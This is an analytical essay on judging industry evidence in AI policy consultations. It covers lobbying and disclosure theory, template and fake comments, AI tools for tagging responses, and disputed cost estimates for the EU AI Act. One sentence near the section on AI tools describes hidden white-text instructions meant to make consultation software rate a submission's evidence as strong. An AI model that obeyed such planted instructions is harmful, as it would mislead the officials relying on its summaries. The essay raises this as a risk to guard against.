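Suppose that half of all models would fail a certain safety test. Sixty of 100 developers have run it, and the 30 whose models passed publish their results. Of the 70 silent developers, 30 know that their models failed and 40 never ran the test. Twenty of those 40 untested models would also fail. A developer's silence should therefore raise the official's estimate that its model would fail from 50% to about 71%. Commercial secrecy weakens this inference further, because some developers may also withhold passing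 results. The official can improve her estimate by asking each developer whether it ran the test and requesting the logs.

Milgrom also considered the case where the decision-maker has time to study only some of the data. If a company has run 20 tests and the official can study five, the company will send the five most favourable. She should then assume that none of the other 15 results was more favourable than the least favourable of those five. This assumption is a useful defence against the excess of information that Wagner described, though she would do better if she could choose the five tests herself.

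### What would a false statement cost?

Officials can seldom check whether a company's threat to leave is real before they have to decide. But if making the threat costs something, the cost may deter companies that are bluffing. Potters and van Winden (1992) modelled interest groups that pay to lobby a policymaker, and showed that the policymaker can learn something from the fact that a group paid.

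Suppose that dropping a rule would save a developer £5 million if it would otherwise stay and comply, but £20 million if it would otherwise have to move. If a convincing lobbying campaign costs £10 million, only a developer that would really move has reason to pay for one. At £1 million both would pay, and at £25 million neither would. The spending therefore helps an official tell a genuine threat from a bluff only when the campaign costs more than a successful bluff would save the developer and less than a successful genuine threat would.

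Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that lobbying can also separate the two kinds of group only partly when the cost is intermediate and the policymaker already leans towards the group's position.

The model also fits AI consultations poorly because the parties' resources differ so much. A developer that would stay under the rule, but would save £50 million without it, would willingly spend £10 million on a false threat to leave. Its large campaign shows that it has a lot at stake, but not that it would leave. A small authors' association may be unable to afford any campaign, even if everything it says is true. Austen-Smith (1997), in *Endogenous Informational Lobbying*, found a related problem in a model where groups pay for access to a legislator and use it only to provide information. The legislator can still get a biased picture,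 partly because some groups are willing to pay more than others.

Officials can look for evidence that is easy for an honest company to produce and hard for a bluffer. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, studied regulation in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party behaved. A developer that intends to move abroad has probably already priced offices there and briefed its board. It can easily send the dated documents, while a bluffer would have to forge them. A new consultant's report on the attractions of another country is much weaker evidence, because either company could buy it for the same price.

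Grossman suggested another approach for claims that are impractical to verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller of good cars can offer a warranty against breakdowns. A government could likewise answer a promise to build a data centre by offering an exemption that ends if construction hasn't started by a certain date. A company that doubted its own promise would value this offer less. However, Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality, whereas a data centre can be late because the electricity grid isn't ready. An honest company might therefore refuse the offer.

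The possibility of an investigation can also discourage false claims. Suppose a false claim would gain a company £5 million if believed, and there is a one-in-five chance that officials will investigate and expose it. On average, the company profits from making the claim only if exposure would cost it less than £20 million. This deterrent will weaken if officials never investigate, because companies will eventually notice. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, studied politicians who would like to rely on lobbyists to avoid the effort of checking. A 1997 comment on that paper, also titled *Lobbying when the Decisionmaker can acquire independent information*, argued that Rasmusen had missed a plausible outcome, and that lobbying does not always fully replace independent investigation.

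### Who would contradict it?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that all the important facts will come out if every side submits evidence. In their model, where the parties provide verifiable information, an official who understands the subject, knows what each party wants and is suitably sceptical may not need competition between the parties, much as Grossman's buyers need only one seller. If she lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough.

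Even a naive official may reach the right decision when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because each side wants to reveal whatever the other hides. This holds if the parties are equally well informed and one of them wants the decision that the full facts would support. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that in other settings the official needs both competing parties and sophisticated scepticism.

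Developers and rights holders disagree on whether AI companies should pay for training data, but developers know more about that data, so a publisher may be unable to contradict a false statement about it. The two sides may also agree on some points. For example, a large developer and a large record label could both be comfortable with licences too expensive for a start-up, and neither would have much reason to raise that problem with officials.

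In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a reason to use partisans even when a neutral investigator is available. In their model, finding evidence takes effort that nobody can observe, and the investigator's reward can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a ministry hires one consultant to look for evidence both for and against a copyright exception, and rewards her if it changes its policy in either direction. If she finds strong evidence for the exception, she has no reason to look for evidence against it, because the two would cancel out and leave the policy unchanged. The ministry can avoid this by hiring two consultants and rewarding each for one side of the case.

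This is a good argument for hearing from advocates, but it works only if both sides can afford to search for evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that evidence refuting a developer's claim exists. If a well-funded opponent would find that evidence 80% of the time if it existed, and finds nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 17%. If the opponent is a charity with one policy officer, who would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. An official who gives both failed searches the same weight will trust the developer far too much in the second case.

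Some claims have no opponent. Lefebvre and Martimort, in a 2026 working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, discuss earlier theories that interest groups specialise in niches partly to soften competition with each other. A group that knows how to rebut a claim may therefore leave the subject to somebody else. Other affected people never form a group. Hobbyists who adapt free models, or patients who might benefit from a medical AI in ten years, are unlikely to send a submission on the cost of documenting training data.

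Advocates also cannot reveal facts that nobody knows. A developer and a campaign group may give confident and opposite forecasts of what AI models will be able to do in three years, but neither is hiding the answer. All the disclosure models assume that somebody has the relevant information. When nobody does, an official who questions both sides more closely may learn how they made their forecasts, but she should remain uncertain about whether either is right.

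### Discarding industry evidence or splitting the difference

An official who ignored everything from industry would be protected from bluffs, but she would also miss informative threats. In the example where only 10% of staying firms bluff, she would keep her estimate at 10% when it should be 53%, and would impose a rule worth £50 million at an expected loss of £105 million. She would also miss admissions against interest, and companies would have no reason to collect good evidence for her in future.

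A fixed discount has a similar problem. If officials halve every cost estimate, companies that expect this can double theirs, and the discount hurts only the companies that told the truth.

Splitting the difference between two estimates rewards exaggeration, even though it looks fair. If a developer puts the cost of a rule at £40 million and a campaign group puts it at £10 million, the midpoint is £25 million. A developer that expects officials to use the midpoint can claim £70 million and raise the midpoint to £40 million. The campaign group can reply with a lower figure, but it can't credibly go below zero, while the developer has no such limit. Rights holders can exaggerate in the same way when they estimate their losses from copying. The true figure may also lie outside the range, for example if both sides left out the cost to small developers.

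The official does better to start with her own estimate and adjust it as far as each piece of evidence justifies. If similar rules have cost similar companies about £12 million, a developer's unsupported claim of £40 million should barely change her estimate. But if another developer claims £18 million and sends timesheets from a nearly identical duty it already meets abroad, she should probably move her estimate for that developer most of the way to £18 million, even though it also wants the rule dropped.

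## Sorting the submissions and tracing who is behind them

Before an official can test a claim, she has to find it among thousands of similar documents. The British consultation on AI training and copyright received 11,520 responses, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official can sort a file like that in five steps:

1. Identify each respondent and whoever funds it.
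2. Group duplicates and letters that share a template.
3. Split each submission into separate claims.
4. Trace each claim to its original source.
5. Record which affected people have not answered.

Sorting the submissions before checking their claims saves work. Once an official knows that 400 letters share a template, she can check its claims once instead of 400 times. She also needs to know who has responded before she can tell who is missing.

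### Who answered and who paid

A respondent that calls itself a coalition of small businesses may represent thousands of firms, or one large company that funds it. Officials need to know whom each respondent represents, who funds it and who paid for any study it cites, but few rules require respondents to disclose this.

British departments often ask representative groups to say whom they represent, but the Consultation Principles don't require anyone to disclose funding. The UK's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients, so consultation responses normally don't appear in it. In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require commenters to give their names. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, requires outsiders who file briefs in its cases to name anyone outside their membership who helped pay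 for the brief.

The EU asks for more disclosure. Non-commercial groups on its Transparency Register must name each donor that gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget. But a think tank funded equally by 11 donors would not have to name any of them, and organisations can usually answer a Commission consultation without registering.

Officials can also ask people who submit studies to disclose their financial ties, as the US workplace safety agency did in 2013 when it was proposing limits on silica dust. A group of Republican senators objected that officials might use the answers to prejudge the comments. That concern is fair, but officials can address it by using the answers only to decide how closely to check a study. An AI consultation form could ask who paid for the research, whether the sponsor could have stopped its publication, and whether outsiders can see the data.

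A trade body's statement may reflect the views of all its members or only a few, so officials should ask how it collected those views and whether any members disagreed. techUK, which represents British technology companies, told the government that some of its members supported the government's preferred copyright option as the "minimum bar necessary" to stay competitive. This wording is careful, but it doesn't show how many members agreed or what the others wanted. Officials should also check for repetition, because the same cost estimate can reach them four times if a developer submits its own response and belongs to three trade bodies.

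### Template letters and what counting shows

The copyright consultation offered four options. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the roughly 10,110 people and organisations that answered through the online portal. Another 1,410 responded by email.

| Option | Share of portal respondents |
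|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases (option 1) | 88% |
| Leave the law unchanged (option 0) | 7% |
| Allow data mining unless the rights holder opts out (option 3, then the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow data mining with no opt-out (option 2) | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

More than 3,000 respondents used template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had distributed. Officials counted each as a separate response. The government had promised that people would read every response without help from AI, so about 80 officials read them and recorded the themes and the positive or negative views in each.

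The template responses don't change the result much. If 3,000 of them came through the portal and all backed option 1, removing them would leave about 5,900 supporters among 7,110 respondents, or 83%.

A bigger problem is that the respondents selected themselves. An illustrator who fears for her income has a much stronger reason to respond than a firm that uses AI to sort invoices. The UK government acknowledges that most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and that the AI users who responded may not represent all the sectors that use AI.

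The 88% is also less clear than it looks, because many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted better enforcement, especially through transparency. Their views were close to those of people who chose no change. When officials later added emailed preferences, support for no change rose from 7% to 10%. If that is a share of all 11,520 respondents, roughly three in ten emailers preferred no change, which suggests that they were a different sort of respondent.

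Respondents who rejected option 3 did so for different reasons. Most creators who opposed it objected to an exception in principle or thought the opt-out wouldn't work. Several AI developers opposed it because they wanted an exception without an opt-out.

The percentages show that the government's preferred option had few supporters in this group and would meet organised resistance from creators, which is useful for ministers to know. But they cannot show what share of the public, or even of musicians, wanted mandatory licensing, or whether an exception would reduce musicians' income or attract AI developers to Britain.

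An official can count responses to learn what respondents want, but she has to weigh their reasons to judge what is probably true. The number of responses helps with that judgment only when respondents have independent knowledge. If 500 illustrators each describe trying and failing to opt their pictures out of AI training, she has 500 observations, though not from a random sample, whereas a letter saying that opt-outs fail is one claim even if 500 people sign it. One widely used template in the copyright consultation stated that option 3 would "disproportionately harm small creators", who are the least likely to opt out. A survey of how many small creators use existing opt-outs would test that claim better than another thousand copies of the template.

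An official shouldn't throw the copies away, however, because some people add to a template. In their study of American AI consultations, Tran and colleagues show two comments that attack AI companies' use of creative work in nearly identical words. One writer was an artist in the animation industry, and the other owned a small animation company. The official can compare each letter with the template and read the differences, where any first-hand evidence will be.

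### Machine-written and fake comments

AI makes template campaigns harder to detect. To find duplicates, Tran and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of comments on the same proposal and flagged pairs more than 90% alike. A campaign that uses a chatbot to rewrite its letter for each supporter would probably escape that test. To catch it, an official would have to group the letters by argument, or by when and how they arrived.

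A dispute over air pollution in southern California shows how hard it is to establish who wrote public comments. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. In Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's founder denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages.

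Planning Magazine reports that the agency had its own suspicions and contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that 60% of the comments were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 95%, and people who reply to such a question may differ from the other senders. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the comments. According to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), 22 state and local officials have asked for a formal investigation. The Sierra Club, which sent their letter and campaigns for cleaner air, is also an interested party.

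The more serious problem is impersonation, which is possible without AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 American proposal about internet regulation were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced millions of them, and a college student on the other side had submitted millions more under invented names. But a real person who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a clear letter has done nothing wrong, and the letter may contain better evidence than she could have expressed alone.

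Officials should therefore spend more effort checking identities and claims than guessing whether software wrote the text. Contacting a random sample of senders takes little effort, and the Californian agency would have learned much more from a larger sample. When a claim could change the decision, an official should ask the respondent for the evidence behind it, whether or not they were in the sample.

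### From submissions to sources

After grouping the letters, the official splits what is left into claims she can check one at a time. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the British government that 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions about it. This figure combines deals with talks that may not lead to a deal. The official should record two claims, ask for a separate number for each, and find out how many members answered the question.

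She then traces each claim to its original source. A trade body might, for example, warn of a £600 million annual cost and cite a newspaper. If the newspaper took the figure from a think tank, which took it from a consultancy's report that the trade body paid for, all four sources rest on one commissioned study. That study may be sound, but she should judge it by its data and methods. The newspaper and the think tank add to its credibility only if they checked the figure themselves.

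Tran and colleagues provide the best available evidence on what respondents cite in AI consultations. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the citations. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, then removed duplicates, attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664. In one of their statistical models, these comments come from only 26 proposals, so some of the 40 apparently contributed none.

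| Type of commenter | Citations per comment, compared with a business comment of the same length | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that own research cited as preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade body or coalition | 1.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Government body | 2.2 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| University | 2.4 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
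| Individual | 0.6 | – | – |

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, mostly to websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade bodies cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may divide the work, with companies writing about their experience and their trade bodies making the legal case.

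Tran and colleagues conclude from these results that public comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture, the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They note, however, that companies also have influence through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. No type of commenter was significantly more likely than another to cite them, after adjusting for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. AI research moves quickly, so officials would miss much of the newest evidence if they ignored preprints, but they can't assume that anyone independent has checked it.

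Citing one's own work was also common. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies, so an official might learn more from a list of frequent self-citers than from sorting respondents into industry and everyone else.

When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of those citations (75 of 117) were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this as a pattern to study further, and the business sample is small. They also write that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but their data show that universities cited their own much more often.

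None of this measures the quality of the evidence. The researchers did not examine whether a cited source supported the sentence that cited it, and a comment can cite many irrelevant sources. Their authorship data are more complete for research articles than for websites, which probably inflates universities' self-citation rate relative to businesses'. Their method would also miss many commissioned studies. If a developer pays a consultancy to write a report and then cites it, the citation looks independent because the report's authors work for the consultancy.

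For officials, the most important limit is that counting citations captures only public sources. A company's most useful evidence is often its own private data, such as staff hours or test logs, which has no citation. The researchers also excluded reports and other material that commenters attached. A developer that sent a letter without citations and attached a detailed cost spreadsheet would appear in this study as a commenter with no evidence.

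### Who has not answered

An official can find which groups are missing from a consultation by listing every group the policy would affect before she opens the responses. She then marks whether each one answered for itself, answered through a representative or said nothing. For a copyright exception, her list would include hospitals and banks that buy AI products as well as novelists and developers.

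The British government set up expert working groups with more than 50 members after its copyright consultation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists music, publishing, film, visual art, video games, research and technology among the members' sectors, but not healthcare, finance or manufacturing. If few organisations from those three sectors also responded to the consultation, officials would need to approach them directly.

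Sorting can also create gaps. Individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments that Tran and colleagues excluded. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of citations, but an official who skipped everything under two pages would miss most of the people writing for themselves.

### Using AI to read the responses

Officials are starting to use AI to sort responses, and the UK has published unusually detailed tests of it. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that uses language models to propose a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and Consult then tags every response with the themes it contains. The Incubator's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult is on trial with a small number of live consultations and that its developers plan a wider release in 2027.

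The tests measure accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a person tags a response with "cost" and "privacy", and the software tags it only with "cost". All of the software's tags are right, so its precision is 1, but it found only half of the themes, so its recall is 0.5. The score is:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to questions in a consultation on disability benefits. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute.

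| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's tags first? | F1, AI against a person | F1, person against person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | – |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Consult, campaign responses on benefits, two reviewers each | Yes | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Consult, campaign responses on benefits, one reviewer each | Yes | 0.86 | – |
| Transport tool, past data | No | 0.75 | – |
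| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | – |

In the transport results, the software scored much higher when reviewers started from its tags, which suggests that people tend to accept what it shows them. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap. In the benefits test, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response, which leaves little time for disagreement.

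The benefits test also compared scores from different phases. The 0.71 for agreement between people came from the first phase, while Consult's 0.82 came from the second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. The phase can matter a lot: on the campaign responses, Consult scored below 0.5 in the first and 0.86 in the second. The developers call these results encouraging, but a jump this large needs an explanation before anyone relies on the higher figure.

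In another test, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. According to the UK government's press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult agreed with "one or both" of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it is easier to match at least one of two groups than to match one particular group. The F1 scores in the same release are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

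These scores still suggest that the tools tag short responses about as consistently as people do. People often make mistakes in this work, and the 80 officials who read the copyright responses will have made some too. The teams that built the tools also ran the tests, so they had an interest in good results, but they published enough detail for outsiders to find the weaknesses. All the tests date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a lot since then.

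Consult's errors are mostly omissions. Reviewers of the benefits responses added 19,047 tags and removed 6,498. In the transport tests, the software working without help found about 75% of the themes that people had found. The Department for Transport cites Ashwin and colleagues, who found that language models' errors in coding interviews were not random and could vary with who was speaking. The department found no such pattern across demographic groups in its own data, and the benefits test showed none between disabled and other respondents.

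An official weighing industry evidence also needs to know whether the software can handle a 40-page submission from a trade body. The benefits test can't show this, because even the responses that took reviewers more than a minute averaged only 70 words. As a sensible precaution, the water review's staff read stakeholder organisations' responses themselves as well as using Consult.

Tagging by theme also discards the information she most needs, because a developer's timesheets and a one-line complaint can both get the same tag, such as "compliance costs". To check whether errors mattered, the Incubator for AI looked at whether they changed the ranking of themes by frequency, and it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. In an AI consultation, the only response with real cost data could easily fall under one of those excluded themes. The transport tool does look for rare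 themes, and the department advises against treating a common theme as more influential or as a measure of public opinion.

Respondents may also start writing submissions to influence the software that processes them. In Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 67% of 144 members of the public agreed that Consult would benefit consultations, but one participant saw manipulation of the model as an unresolved risk. For example, a respondent could use white text on a white page to hide instructions telling the software to describe the respondent's evidence as strong. Officials can use AI to group submissions and find passages about cost, but they should open the original document before relying on any claim in it.

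## Checking claims about compliance costs

Once an official has traced a cost estimate to its source, she can usually take it apart with the standard cost model. This method began in the Netherlands as a way to measure paperwork, and most EU governments now use it for compliance costs more widely. It multiplies a few ordinary quantities:

> total cost = (hours × hourly cost of staff + purchases) × times a year × number of firms × (1 − share firms would do anyway)

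Suppose a rule requires AI developers to publish a safety report twice a year. Each report takes 60 hours of staff time at £50 an hour, plus £1,000 for outside testing, so it costs £4,000. If 2,000 firms must publish, the total is £16 million a year. But if the firms would have done 40% of this work without the rule (analysts call this the business-as-usual share), the rule costs them only £9.6 million.

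A trade body could accept all of these figures for a single report and still claim a cost of £40 million, by assuming that the rule covers 5,000 firms and that none of them would have done any of the work without it. Raising the time per report from 60 hours to 70 adds only £1.2 million to the official's estimate, so she should check the number of firms and the business-as-usual share before she argues about hours.

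The model assumes a normally efficient firm. It leaves out benefits and some real costs, such as sales lost while a product waits for approval. One-off costs, such as £50,000 for new software, need to be listed separately from annual costs.

### The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets a university place. The Commission had paid for a cost study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Three months later the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry American think tank, published a far higher estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost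 20%. The Center's press release, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025.

Both sides were using the same data. The CEPS-led study, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost for a notional "unit" of AI that takes €170,000 to develop, and then scaled it up:

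1. Meeting the five main requirements takes about 343 hours of work a year. At €32 an hour, that is €10,977.
2. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time add €18,300, for a total of €29,277, or about 17% of the €170,000.
3. A high forecast of EU spending on AI in 2025 was €66 billion, or about 390,000 units. Applying the cost to all of them gives €11.4 billion.
4. Deducting 36% for work that firms would do anyway leaves €7.3 billion.
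5. If only 10% of AI systems are high-risk, the cost is €726 million.

The Center seems to have stopped after the third step. CEPS reached the same conclusion in its reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), and called the result grossly exaggerated. The study's high figures at the third step add up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. The Center's €10.9 billion for 2025 is slightly below the study's €11.4 billion, so the Center may have rounded or adjusted something.

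The table shows how the 2025 figure changes when the cost per unit stays the same. The middle column uses the study's starting estimate of the business-as-usual share.

| Share of AI spending covered | Nothing deducted | 9% deducted | 36% deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €11.4 billion | €10.4 billion | €7.3 billion |
| 35% | €4.0 billion | €3.6 billion | €2.5 billion |
| 15% | €1.7 billion | €1.6 billion | €1.1 billion |
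| 10% | €1.1 billion | €1.0 billion | €0.7 billion |
| 5% | €0.6 billion | €0.5 billion | €0.4 billion |

Mueller defended the estimate in an exchange with the Commission that Tech Monitor published. He argued that the Commission had picked 10% arbitrarily, that the sectors the Act calls high-risk make up as much as 35% of the European economy, and that regulators could lengthen the list later. The Commission and CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses of AI, not whole sectors. A school that uses AI to plan bus routes would not face the high-risk duties.

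CEPS was right about this, so the proposal does not support a figure as high as 35%. Even at 35%, the five-year cost would be about €11 billion, not €31 billion. The investment forecast has the same weakness, since most AI spending would not incur the 17% cost.

But Mueller was right that nobody had measured the 10%. Renda and colleagues wrote that the true share was unknown and would depend on how the law defined high-risk, and the Commission's range was 5% to 15%. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business uses of AI. It judged 18% to be high-risk and could not clearly classify another 40%. Those 106 were not a random sample, but they suggest that 10% could easily have been too low. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) also argued, in *More Than Meets The AI*, that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would cover a lot of ordinary software.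 EU lawmakers later narrowed the definition and exempted some systems in the high-risk areas, so neither side's share applies to the law they passed.

The business-as-usual deduction is also weak. Renda and colleagues had no survey of what companies already did. They assumed that the IT industry would do half the work anyway, ranked other industries by how much data they use, and assumed that most would catch up over time. The average deduction therefore rose from about 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. Part of that rise reflects savings from firms getting used to the new law, not work they would have done without it. If the deduction had stayed at 9%, the 2025 cost would be about €1 billion instead of €726 million.

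Mueller's sharper objection to this deduction was to ask why the law was necessary if companies already did the work. The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. A law can matter a great deal for the minority of firms that cut corners, but an official who deducts the cost of work that firms already do must also leave the benefits of that work out of her case for the law.

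The dates are also a problem. The forecast covered the five years from 2021 to 2025, but the Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its high-risk duties were not due to apply before August 2026. Companies therefore cannot have spent €31 billion on meeting those duties in that period, whatever the duties turn out to cost.

### What a small firm would pay

The Center also reported that a small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000. CEPS objected that its own figures were "actually different". It had estimated that a firm would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the documented procedures a company uses to control how it builds and tests its products), plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suggested that the Center had probably added the two together.

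The Center for Data Innovation probably did combine the cost of setting up and maintaining a quality management system with the cost of having one product examined, but so did the CEPS study by Renda and colleagues, which gives a total of €264,400 to €401,450. The Center's mistake was to apply that range, which is for a company with 100 employees, to businesses with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a company with 50 employees, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

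CEPS also stressed that only a firm without a quality management system would pay the full amount. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already had such systems and so would incur no additional costs. But the CEPS study estimates that a firm with 50 employees and an existing system would still pay €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year. About €62,000 of this is for a member of staff to oversee the system. The study elsewhere treats having such a person as normal practice for these firms, but even without that expense the cost is close to €100,000 or more. (The study's main table swaps the headings for firms with and without a system.) Commission staff nevertheless left the cost of quality management out of the official impact assessment and told reporters that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*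 (2021).

These figures come largely from one person, an expert on health software at Philips, which makes medical devices. Renda and colleagues interviewed him and asked what a company with 100 employees would spend to launch one device. They then showed his estimates to a workshop, where six of the 11 people who answered a survey called them the most realistic. He knew the subject well and may have been right, but his employer would be subject to the law. Medical devices also face stricter rules than most software, so his estimates may not fit a company that sells recruitment software.

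### Was the official figure too low?

Some critics thought the Commission's figures were too low. At a workshop in October 2020, most of the experts told the study team that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. They also expected testing to cost more, because there was no agreed way to test AI systems. The team left out lawyers' and consultants' fees, although companies considered them an important cost and lawyers charged €250 to €1,600 an hour.

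An official can test how much these objections matter. Doubling the cost of staff raises the cost per unit from €29,277 to about €53,000, or 31% of the unit's value. With 10% of systems covered and the 36% deduction, the 2025 total rises from €726 million to about €1.3 billion. Twenty hours of a lawyer's time at €500 an hour would add €10,000 per unit. These corrections are large enough for a small developer to notice, but they leave the total far below €10.9 billion.

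The study separately estimates the cost of conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale. Including this cost doubles the 2025 total to €1.45 billion. An official comparing two estimates should make sure that both include it or that neither does.

The Commission's final estimate put the maximum cost at about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, roughly a third of the study's €29,277. If the two figures cover the same work, the Commission was assuming that such a company already did two-thirds of it. Renda and colleagues had assumed no more than half, even for the IT industry. Haataja and Bryson, who studied the costs for individual organisations, discussed the Center's analysis and criticised the Commission's.

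Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a new assessment in his *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. His complaints about the wage and the missing legal fees were fair. But he also wrote that high-risk sectors could make up 35% of the economy and that a typical small firm could lose 40% of its profits. Both figures match those of the Center, which he did not credit. He also changed "up to" €400,000 to "at least" €400,000. The 40% assumes a €1 million profit and the maximum first-year cost. In later years, the €71,400 for maintenance would take about 7% of that profit.

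The €31 billion figure spread in the same way. The "$36 billion" in ITIF's *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021) is the same sum in dollars, and ITIF is the Center's parent organisation. The figure in the press release, the headlines and the Tech Monitor article comes from a single multiplication.

New evidence would have to come from companies' actual experience. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) does at least draw on in-depth interviews, which the trade body arranged with nine start-ups and small firms. It chose all nine from the nominees for its own award. Such interviews can show which duties confuse a small developer, but nine hand-picked firms are not a sound basis for estimating what an average developer would pay.

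### Checking the government's savings claims

Governments also exaggerate, particularly when they want credit for cutting red tape. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act, and estimated that it would save businesses at least €5 billion by 2029. The calculations are in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which officials prepared in place of a full impact assessment.

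The €5 billion consists of one-off savings of €1.04 billion and three years of annual savings of up to €1.34 billion. The Commission calculated the annual figure from the top of each range, so "at least" is wrong. Nearly half of the total comes from simpler rules on website cookies, and another fifth from cloud computing contracts. The changes to the AI Act account for up to €429 million a year, or about a quarter of the total.

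| Change to the AI Act | Claimed saving per year | Calculation | Source of the main input |
|---|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | Officials' judgment, after an industry survey |
| Delay high-risk rules until technical standards are ready | €68–204 million | 34% × €200–600 million | Industry survey |
| Simplify documents for firms just above the small-business limit | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | Officials' assumptions |
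| End registration of exempted systems | €148,500 | 1,485 firms × 2.5 hours × €40 | Officials' assumptions and wage statistics |

The survey behind the first two rows went to companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. It was open for two weeks and received 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. All the respondents would gain from lighter duties. The Commission had few alternatives, since most of the Act did not yet apply. It conceded that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act cost businesses.

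The 34% is the average cost increase companies expected if they had to comply before technical standards existed. Among those who answered this question, 20% expected a rise of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. If we use the middle of each range, and exactly 80% for the top group, the average is 34% only when those who gave no figure count as zero. Leaving them out gives an average of 57%, which would raise the government's estimate of the maximum saving from €204 million to €340 million.

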